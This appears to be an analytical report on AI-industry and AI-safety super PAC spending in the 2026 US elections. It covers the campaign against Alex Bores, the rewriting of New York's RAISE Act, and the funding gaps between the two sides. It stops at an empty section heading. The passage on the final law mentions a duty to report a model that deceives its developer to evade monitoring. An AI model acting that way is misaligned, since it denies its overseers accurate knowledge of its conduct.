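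The money may still have been useful. Some of the 18 candidates may have been underdogs, in which case ten wins would be a good result. A super PAC can also support a candidate who is sure to win in order to earn gratitude, and that might be a sensible way to buy access. But a win of that kind is not evidence that voters share the industry's views or that the industry can decide elections.

Counting races also leaves out how much was spent on each one. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost. The crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. The industry's super PACs did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive contests supported winners. Meta and its allies saw the same pattern in California, where money seemed to matter most in races between members of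 the same party.

Leading the Future's record looks worse by this method too. White concludes that the crypto and AI super PACs won the races they were always going to win, but spent most of their money in competitive races on candidates who lost. Leading the Future spent the most supporting Graham and Jackson, who both lost and together accounted for about 22% of its spending in support of candidates. A simple win rate gives Jackson's defeat, on which the group spent $1.4 million, the same weight as Yarbrough's victory, on which it spent $130,000.

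The Texas primaries matter more than White's argument might suggest, though, because a seat can be safe for a party while its primary is wide open. If American Mission's ads helped Gober or Steinmann through a crowded field, the group may have chosen a member of Congress for a few hundred thousand dollars, less than any general election campaign would need to do the same.

### Donors who backed away

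The network's money problems began before November. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted them. Employees had criticized his gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and some later pooled money for a rival super PAC. Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions.

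Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. In October, a representative of Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, said that Conway regretted giving money to the network (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

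Conway had given only $500,000, so the loss of his support mattered mainly as a sign that Democrats were uncomfortable. A network that supports both parties needs donors who can accept that some of their money will help the party they oppose. Fairshake had the same problem. White reported that some of its largest donors from 2024 moved to openly partisan groups before the 2026 elections.

Hashim and Irwin think the network also misjudged the public and defended unpopular positions, such as overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them. Their newsletter, Transformer, is not neutral, since its reporting helped provoke the anger among OpenAI's staff. But they point out that in the fall the network spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Spending like that may gain the network an ally in Congress, but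 it does not deter anyone from regulating AI.

### Whether it was counter-mobilization

Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. New York and California were close to enacting their frontier AI laws, and the network chose both states for its first operations, along with Illinois and Ohio.

Its leaders, Vlasto and Moffatt, also described it as a response to an opponent. They told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of regulation, and that their network would be "the counterforce going into next year". "Vast" was an exaggeration if they meant safety advocates, who had no comparable election fund at the time, but the phrase could also cover the governors, parents' groups and others who had defeated the moratorium.

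The later spending fits less well overall. The $8.2 million spent against Bores clearly fits, because it targeted a safety advocate after his bill had succeeded. Most of the other $29.4 million supported friendly candidates in races where safety laws were not an issue. That is closer to ordinary political spending by an industry that expects Congress to regulate it, even if the donors hoped it would also help them against safety advocates.

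Kovacevich's comparison with crypto explains Leading the Future's launch better than a feud between two companies does. The network could also have been a response to Anthropic's support for state safety laws, which began with SB 1047, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the network had launched. In elections, at least, Anthropic's spending was a response to Leading the Future's. Public First started months after Leading the Future in order to counter it, and Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit in February 2026.

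By the fall of 2026, the network was also fighting local opposition to data centers, which came mainly from residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise. It created Building the Future to help candidates who favored data centers. The $2.5 million it spent was still counter-mobilization, but mostly against opposition that safety advocates had not started and did not control.

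## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its only target because he had sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly, is a former Palantir engineer with a master's degree in machine learning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Six months later, Bores lost a congressional primary in which AI super PACs spent about $27 million.

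### What the legislature passed

The bill passed on June 12, 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Like SB 1047, it defined these as models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

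Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety plan and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also needed safeguards against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The definition covered only harm involving a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The strictest clause banned releasing any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53, which California enacted that September, has no such ban.

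Bores had already made concessions to the industry. He sent the largest AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He consulted companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. He dropped a requirement for outside audits because, he said, the industry refused to accept it (TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). Bores complained that some California venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and later paid for a campaign to kill the bill.

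### Six months of lobbying the governor

Hochul had until the end of the year to act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes the legislature agrees to make to a bill it has already passed. Opponents could therefore ask for a veto and settle for a weaker law if they didn't get one.

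Five days after the vote, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, urged Hochul to reject the bill on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association. He compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible when a driver speeds. The comparison was exaggerated, because only the attorney general could sue under the act, and a harm that another person inflicted counted only if the developer had substantially contributed to it and could have foreseen and prevented it. Hedger had a stronger case that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were vague. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable".

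The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, also opposed the bill. It called the bill "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that universities joined the push against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the veto campaign (Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025)).

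The American Innovators Network, the coalition that also fought California's chatbot bill, signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. Transformer found that it also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times. Gounardes's office said opponents had spent "millions". The public record does not confirm that total, but it is possible, because Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

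Supporters also lobbied, with more than 150 parents asking Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. Labor groups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed it. Hochul's campaign received money from both sides. The investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, a local industry group, held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen, executive editor of the liberal magazine The American Prospect. Bores held one for her that raised $250,000.

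### What Hochul changed

On December 9, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of SB 53, with few changes. Legislators won back some provisions before she signed the act on December 19. The full rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, followed in 2026.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as Hochul's proposal |
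| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Distilled models | Specifically covered | No specific clause | No specific clause |
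| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | Not reported | More than 50 |
| New regulator | None | Not reported | Office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

The revenue threshold matters for a company that has built a powerful model but has little revenue. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to run large training projects without earning revenue. The June bill would have required it to publish a safety plan once it had trained a frontier model and spent $100 million on training. The final law does not require a plan until the company's annual revenue passes $500 million, although some lighter duties apply to all frontier developers.

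Legislators recovered the 72-hour deadline but not the June bill's broad definition of an incident. The June bill would have required a company to report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as soon as the theft was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. One exception to the injury requirement is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which the company must report if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

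Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). It was stricter than SB 53 on deadlines and repeat violations, and it created a regulator that can write further rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the core transparency requirements survived largely intact. But the final law dropped the ban on unsafe releases, which had been the act's main advance over a disclosure law.

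### Which changes came from the industry

The best-documented industry win came before the bill even passed, when Bores dropped the audits. For the later changes, the evidence is mixed.

Hochul's use of California's wording matches a public request from Tech:NYC, whose representative told The New York Times that the group wanted the act to be more like the California law, Dayen reports. When Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) called the alignment "a positive step". But Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites anonymous sources who said that her first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had wanted and that the group preferred some of the original bill's language.

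Dropping the ban on unsafe releases fits NetChoice's complaint about vague standards. Hochul gave a similar explanation, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The lower penalties fit NetChoice's warning about financial risk. But NetChoice had asked for a veto and suggested no edits or alternative penalties, so its letter is only indirect evidence.

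No one publicly asked for the revenue threshold or for the removal of the distillation clause. Venture capitalists had a motive to want the threshold, which spares startups that are still losing money, but that doesn't show that they asked for it. Bores and Gounardes had included the distillation clause partly to cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and American companies had little reason to want a competitor exempted. The simplest explanation is that both changes came with the California text.

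Other changes went against the industry. Developers must pay for the new office, and the largest must regularly send it summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that Leading the Future had scared Hochul. The network released its first ad against Bores in the same week as her proposal, more than six months before the primary, so the ad may have been partly meant for her. It would have had little time to change her mind, but the network had announced its campaign against him three weeks earlier. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Hochul also had a reasonable policy reason to copy California. Two states with matching laws are harder to attack as a patchwork, and Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws.

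### The first target

Leading the Future named Bores as a target on November 17, 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores was also a convenient target because he was running for the seat of a retiring representative, Jerry Nadler, in New York's 12th District in Manhattan. The network would not have to attack an incumbent, and the Democratic primary would effectively choose the next member of Congress.

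The first ad said the RAISE Act "hands AI to state regulators" and would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". Unlike most AI super PAC ads that year, it discussed AI. Bores had expected attacks that had little to do with his policies, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). His work at Palantir also became an issue. He had quit the company during Trump's first term, citing concerns about its work on immigration enforcement.

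Bores made the attack part of his campaign. He said that if the network's backers feared regulation by someone who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves", according to Common Dreams. He also used the attack to raise money (Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*).

It became harder for Bores to campaign against AI money once groups with ties to Anthropic began spending millions to support him. In a televised debate, rivals pressed him about that support and argued that his proposals would favor technology companies, according to Particle.news' *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary*.

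### Reconciling the spending figures

Published totals differ because reporters counted on different dates and included different groups. Three counts date from around the primary. One is in the Associated Press story *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Another is in an election night report by City & State (2026), which used Politico's tally. The third is in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes a story in The Verge.

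| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, plus a pledge from Chris Larsen |
| City & State, June 23 | About $8 million | About $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's |
| AInauten, after the vote | $8.15 million | $19.26 million | PACs with ties to Anthropic |
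| Jenkins, August 16 | $8 million | Nearly $19 million | Three AI-focused PACs |
| Citation Needed, whole election cycle | $8.2 million | Not included | None |

Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire behind Grow California, is also an investor in Anthropic.

The lowest commonly cited figure for spending in support of Bores, $13 million, covers only Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by some OpenAI employees, spent another $285,000. That leaves nearly $6 million of the $19 million for the third group, which was probably Larsen's. Sledge puts both sides' combined spending at $21.3 million because he counts only the Leading the Future and Public First networks.

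The $8.15 million and the $19.26 million make up the $27 million in spending that headlines described as a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic. That label is too simple, because OpenAI itself did not finance Leading the Future, and Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from using its gift on elections. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports a larger total of more than $40 million, which covers all outside spending, including by groups with no particular interest in AI.

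### Did the money decide the race?

On June 23, 2026, Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%, according to AInauten. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, Rogelberg reports. He had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

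Lasher had strong advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for both Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs (Nichols 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). Bloomberg also contributed $10 million to support him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Lasher campaigned on his long history in Democratic politics and on issues such as housing and affordability.

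Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win and that, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin supports stricter AI rules and did not identify the polls. By May 21, an Emerson College poll had the two men about even (The Verge Today (2026)).

The AI groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as the one attacking him, but total spending on the two sides was close. The $8.2 million spent against Bores and Bloomberg's $10 million gave Lasher about $18 million in help, compared with about $19 million for Bores. The two sides' spending may have largely canceled out, so Bores's loss doesn't show that money had no effect.

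The result was also close enough that the attack ads could have mattered. Bores would have won if slightly more than 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher. Nobody has published evidence that could separate the effect of the ads from that of Lasher's endorsements. Lasher would most likely have won without any AI money, and probably by more, because the spending for Bores and the publicity from the attack helped Bores catch up. Even if the attack did defeat Bores, Leading the Future gained little on policy, because Lasher had also cosponsored the RAISE Act.

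Neither network got what it wanted, according to Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress. Leading the Future failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat. He told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Did the attack backfire?

Calvin told Axios that the "backlash" against Leading the Future had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also noticed that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. When Axios asked for comment, Leading the Future cofounder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework.

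Bores's rise in the polls is evidence for this view, but an assemblyman with little name recognition might have risen anyway as voters began to pay attention. The $19 million in support could also explain his rise, although the attack partly caused that support. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future, and its donors would have had much less reason to spend so heavily on a single House primary without the threat to Bores.

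The evidence that the attack turned AI into a deciding issue is weaker. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had gained more importance among American voters than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. The two leading candidates in the 12th District also broadly agreed about AI, so voters who cared about it had no obvious reason to reject Lasher. Sledge suggests that the race may have forced the industry to be less visible for the rest of the midterms. That fits the network's caution in the fall, but growing public anger about data centers and jobs would have been a good reason for caution anyway.

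The attack did make Bores more prominent. In September 2026, he and his former chief of staff launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that had already raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. It plans to work through existing groups in 11 battleground states and help Democrats agree on an AI agenda. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress contacted him in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, so the resignation may have prompted them more than his campaign did.

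### Did it deter other legislators?

Bores warned that the spending would discourage state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. Before the vote, the researcher Molly White predicted in Michigan Public that whichever super PAC won would use the victory as "sort of a threat towards other candidates". Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future's message was that politicians who push for AI rules without consulting the industry will become targets. But Bores had shown companies his drafts and removed the audits they disliked, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that consulting the industry offers little protection.

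Legislators have shown little sign of being deterred so far. The Illinois legislature passed its frontier safety bill almost unanimously in 2026, after the campaign against Bores had begun. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate the same day Bores lost. He had criticized AI super PACs during his campaign, and he told Axios afterwards that "the issues and my focus won't" change. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary.

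These examples are limited. The Illinois legislators voted before they knew whether Bores would lose, and Fiefia was already committed to the issue. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also override state safety laws, as Leading the Future wants. The legislators most likely to be deterred are those who have never sponsored an AI bill, and nobody can observe the bills they decide not to write. If the attack did influence an elected official, it was most likely Hochul, but the evidence for that is an anonymous source's guess.

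In state legislative races, the network has mostly offered support instead of threats. It endorsed 18 Republican candidates in eight states, Jenkins reports.

The 2027 legislative sessions will better test whether the campaign against Bores made state legislators afraid to sponsor bills like the RAISE Act, because most legislatures had finished their regular sessions by the time he lost. The government affairs firm MultiState counted nearly 1,100 state AI bills in 2025, according to Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. Most of them had nothing to do with frontier safety, so the total could keep rising even if legislators were afraid to sponsor safety bills. A more useful measure will be how many legislators sponsor frontier safety bills for the first time, especially among those who hope to run for Congress.

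## Who pays for the safety side, and how large the gap is

Most of the money spent supporting Alex Bores came from a super PAC that did not exist when New York's legislature passed his bill. Safety advocates and their donors built an election operation in about a year. By one count it outspent the industry's super PACs in 2026, but the industry still has far more lobbyists and more money in reserve for elections.

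### Public First and its committees

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group. It has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC collects donations and passes most of them on.

Leading the Future also has a committee for each party, but its largest donors gave to a super PAC, which has to name them. Public First's election money comes mostly from its nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Public First Action supplied $15.4 million of that (74%). By December the PAC had spent $18.5 million on races. That total included $15 million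 for Bores, which is $2 million more than in earlier counts.

Public First PAC is smaller and more open about its donors, whom Transformer lists. It had raised $4.9 million by the end of September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees gave nearly $2.2 million between them. The six supplied 64% of the total. Public First Action gave $1 million, and a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000.

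The nonprofit itself had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group's organizers credited a backlash against super PACs that attack supporters of AI regulation. Only Anthropic has announced a large gift to the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell who gave most of the other $60 million.

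### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February and a second $20 million in July. Anthropic said in July that neither gift may fund efforts to elect or defeat a candidate at any level of government.

The public learned of this condition in April. Reporters at Bloomberg, The Washington Post and other outlets had assumed that the first gift would pay for election ads, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the condition after the newsletter Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the reporters' mistake had helped Public First by making the group look like a match for Leading the Future.

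The article was premature in concluding that Public First might be a "paper tiger" because it could not spend Anthropic's money on elections. Public First's super PACs had by then disclosed $3.48 million in spending, and Jobs and Democracy PAC alone later spent more than five times as much, mostly with money the nonprofit had raised from other donors.

The condition is also less restrictive than it sounds. Public First Action ran an ad that said New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it might count as public education under tax law. And if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend other donors' money on elections.

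Under a second rule, Anthropic's gifts can raise the amount that Public First Action may spend on elections. Election work may not be the "primary" activity of a 501(c)(4) group, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending. Suppose Public First Action raised $100 million by late July, counting Anthropic's second gift, and spent it all. It could put almost $50 million into elections, all of it from other donors. Without Anthropic's $40 million, it would have $60 million and could put less than $30 million into elections. Anthropic's gifts could therefore raise the limit by about $20 million without paying for any election ads. By the end of September, the group had given at least $16.4 million to its super PACs, well below either limit.

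### Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and Scott Wiener

Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the group's super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by October.

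The group's donors from OpenAI attracted attention because they were opposing a network that their company's president had financed. Seven OpenAI employees had given just over $215,000 by mid-July, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That is less than 2% of what the group had raised by October. Two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, also support the group, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

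Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending in October, has closer ties to the Democratic Party. One of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they care mainly about who controls AI, whereas Public First's donors worry more about catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance supports tighter safety rules for frontier companies, so counting it on the safety side is reasonable, but a teachers' union and an Anthropic researcher may have different priorities when Congress writes a law.

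The two groups mostly attacked candidates, and Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, a count that includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he is on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the broader swing to Democrats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Some Democrats objected to the group's attacks on fellow Democrats because they feared the attacks could help elect Republicans.

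Public First spent more of its money on supporting allies. In October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Hashim and Irwin. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco, so the safety side now has the author of a frontier AI law in Congress, after failing to get Bores elected. Wiener had represented the city in the state Senate for years and might well have won without the help.

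### Why philanthropic money is hard to use in politics

Before 2025, safety groups relied mainly on philanthropy. Curi reports that many have been well funded for years, including by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has close ties to leaders of AI companies, especially Anthropic.

Federal law makes it hard to turn such grants into political influence. A charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts may not support or oppose candidates. It may lobby, but the spending test that many charities choose caps lobbying at $1 million a year, and charities with budgets under $17 million have lower caps. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. A safety group can therefore have a large research staff and a very small lobbying budget.

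A 501(c)(4) group has no such cap on lobbying, though its donors cannot deduct their gifts. The lack of a cap gives donors who want to change laws a reason to support Public First Action or the nonprofit arm of Guardrails Alliance instead of an older research charity.

### Measuring the gap

The size of the resource gap, and even which side is ahead, depends on the measure.

| Measure | Industry side | Safety side | Comparison |
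|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC spending, Transformer's count | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Safety side ahead by 1.6 to 1 |
| Super PAC spending, estimate from Citation Needed's count | $39.6 million | $39.4 million | About even |
| Super PAC cash, June 30, 2026 | $31.5 million in Leading the Future's main account | $2.5 million in four accounts | Industry ahead by more than 12 to 1 |
| Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $26.8 million from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | $3.5 million from Anthropic | Industry ahead by 7.6 to 1 |
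| Lobbying staff on AI, 2025 | About 5,010 lobbyist-client pairings for corporations and trade groups | Fewer than 1,100 for all other clients | Industry ahead by at least 4.6 to 1 |

The first row, which Gage took from Transformer's tracker on November 6, probably overstates the safety side's lead. Hashim and Irwin, also writing for Transformer, had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, so the total for the whole industry side must have been at least that much three weeks later.

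Citation Needed counts $37.6 million for Leading the Future. Stan, also using White's figures, gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, which leaves $41.4 million for everyone else. About $2 million of that probably belongs on the industry side, because Alliance for a Better Future spent roughly that much on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. The two sides would then be almost exactly even.

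The New York primary accounts for much of the safety side's spending. Without that race, the safety side's lead in Transformer's count shrinks from $16.5 million to about $5 million. In the estimate from White's figures, the industry leads by about $11 million.

The safety side does well on election spending partly because its super PACs spend money almost as fast as they get it. Leading the Future raised $80.8 million and spent less than half of it on races. Holding the rest back made sense for a network that wanted politicians to worry about what it might do next. Safety donors wanted to help particular candidates whom the industry had attacked or might attack. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving because he did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

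The safety side has more money in reserve than the $2.5 million in its super PACs. That total is the sum of balances reported by Axios: about $494,000 in Public First PAC, $1.3 million in Jobs and Democracy PAC, $315,000 in Defending Our Values PAC and $400,000 in Guardrails Alliance. But Public First Action, a nonprofit, had sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in that quarter alone and could send more. Carson said in April that the nonprofit had over $50 million in cash, according to Axios, but its current balance is not public.

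The industry also has undisclosed reserves in Build American AI, a nonprofit. Another nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, is led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, and plans to spend $100 million. It has the same tax status as Public First Action, so most of that money cannot go to election campaigns either.

Estimates of Leading the Future's own cash in October ranged from just over $20 million (Hashim and Irwin's article) to $34 million (Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis). Even the lower figure was far more than the $1.1 million that Public First PAC and Jobs and Democracy PAC had between them at the end of September.

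Among the gaps that one generous donor could not quickly close, the safety side is furthest behind in lobbying. The table probably understates this gap, because it counts all of Anthropic's lobbying as safety work, although at most five of the 25 matters in the company's second-quarter filing concerned safety rules. Much of the other companies' lobbying had nothing to do with safety either, and the table leaves out spending by nonprofits and trade groups. But safety charities alone could make up the difference of $23.3 million in six months only if about 47 of them lobbied at the legal maximum.

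A donor alarmed by an attack ad can write a check the same week, but lobbying requires permanent staff who know the committees and their members. Large companies already employ lobbyists to work on taxes, chips, copyright and government contracts, and can assign them to a safety bill when one appears. Safety groups have to raise the money for each lobbyist they hire.

### The charge of regulatory capture

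Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. They argue that the safety side is one part of the AI industry trying to gain an advantage over the rest. The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz together as "Big AI", a very small group with a financial interest in how the government regulates AI. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth close to $1 trillion.

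When Anthropic announced its first gift, it responded to the charge by arguing that good AI policy means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

This argument is more convincing for some rules than for others. SB 53 exempts companies with little revenue from most of its duties, so it does little to keep startups out of the market, and Google, Meta and OpenAI can easily afford to comply. Anthropic gains at most a small advantage from such a law. In July the company went further and asked for independent evaluation of dangerous models and a way for governments to block their release. Those powers could delay Anthropic's products as well as its competitors'.

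The accusation is more persuasive for trade policy. Anthropic listed export controls on AI chips among the priorities it shared with Public First Action, and it also wants the government to stop competitors from copying American models through distillation. Both policies would hurt Chinese companies that sell cheaper alternatives to its products, so Anthropic is asking for protection from foreign competitors as well as for rules on itself. National security officials support chip controls for their own reasons, so Anthropic's interest does not make the policy wrong.

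Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave to safety super PACs, though they had no obvious commercial reason to help Anthropic. This complicates the idea of a simple fight between Anthropic and its rivals. But they gave much less than Anthropic's employees, who stand to gain if the company does well.

### A few wealthy donors

Public First PAC depends on a few donors about as heavily as Leading the Future does. Seven individuals and Public First Action gave all but about $10,000 of the PAC's $4.9 million. Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from four people, according to Transformer, and their gifts were far larger.

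Donor secrecy is a bigger problem on the safety side than on the industry side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, but that it is not the group's main tool for influencing elections. Public First gets most of its election money from its nonprofit. A voter in New York's 12th District could find out that Greg Brockman had helped pay for the ads against Bores, but not who had paid for most of the ads supporting him.

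Supporters of the safety groups can reply that they are responding to an opponent who spent first. Donors told Curi they feared industry money would keep candidates quiet about an unpopular technology. That fear explains why they gave, but not why the largest donors should remain anonymous, and Public First could answer the criticism by naming them. Guardrails Alliance can partly answer the charge of elitism because its union money comes from organizations that represent many members.

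### Whether advocates can criticize their largest donor

Anthropic's $40 million was up to 40% of what Public First Action had raised by late July. A group in that position might avoid proposals that would hurt Anthropic, even if the company never asked it to.

The policies that Anthropic and Public First Action shared in February were fairly mild. They included transparency, a federal framework, export controls and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did not include liability for catastrophic harm or a ban on releasing unsafe models, two of the strictest parts of earlier state bills. Anthropic may have chosen the group because the group already held these views, so the list does not prove that money influenced the group.

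Public First's election spending is evidence against the charge that it wants only to please Anthropic. Its super PACs spent more on Bores than on anyone else, even though his original bill's ban on unsafe releases would have applied to Anthropic too. They could have backed candidates who posed less risk to Anthropic.

A better test would be a bill on which safety advocates and Anthropic clearly disagreed, such as one to stop companies from training more powerful models. Public First Action could lose a large share of its income by supporting such a bill. It could protect itself by raising more from people with no connection to AI companies. Older safety groups that depend on Coefficient Giving may have a weaker version of the same problem, because Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic.

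### OpenAI's subpoenas

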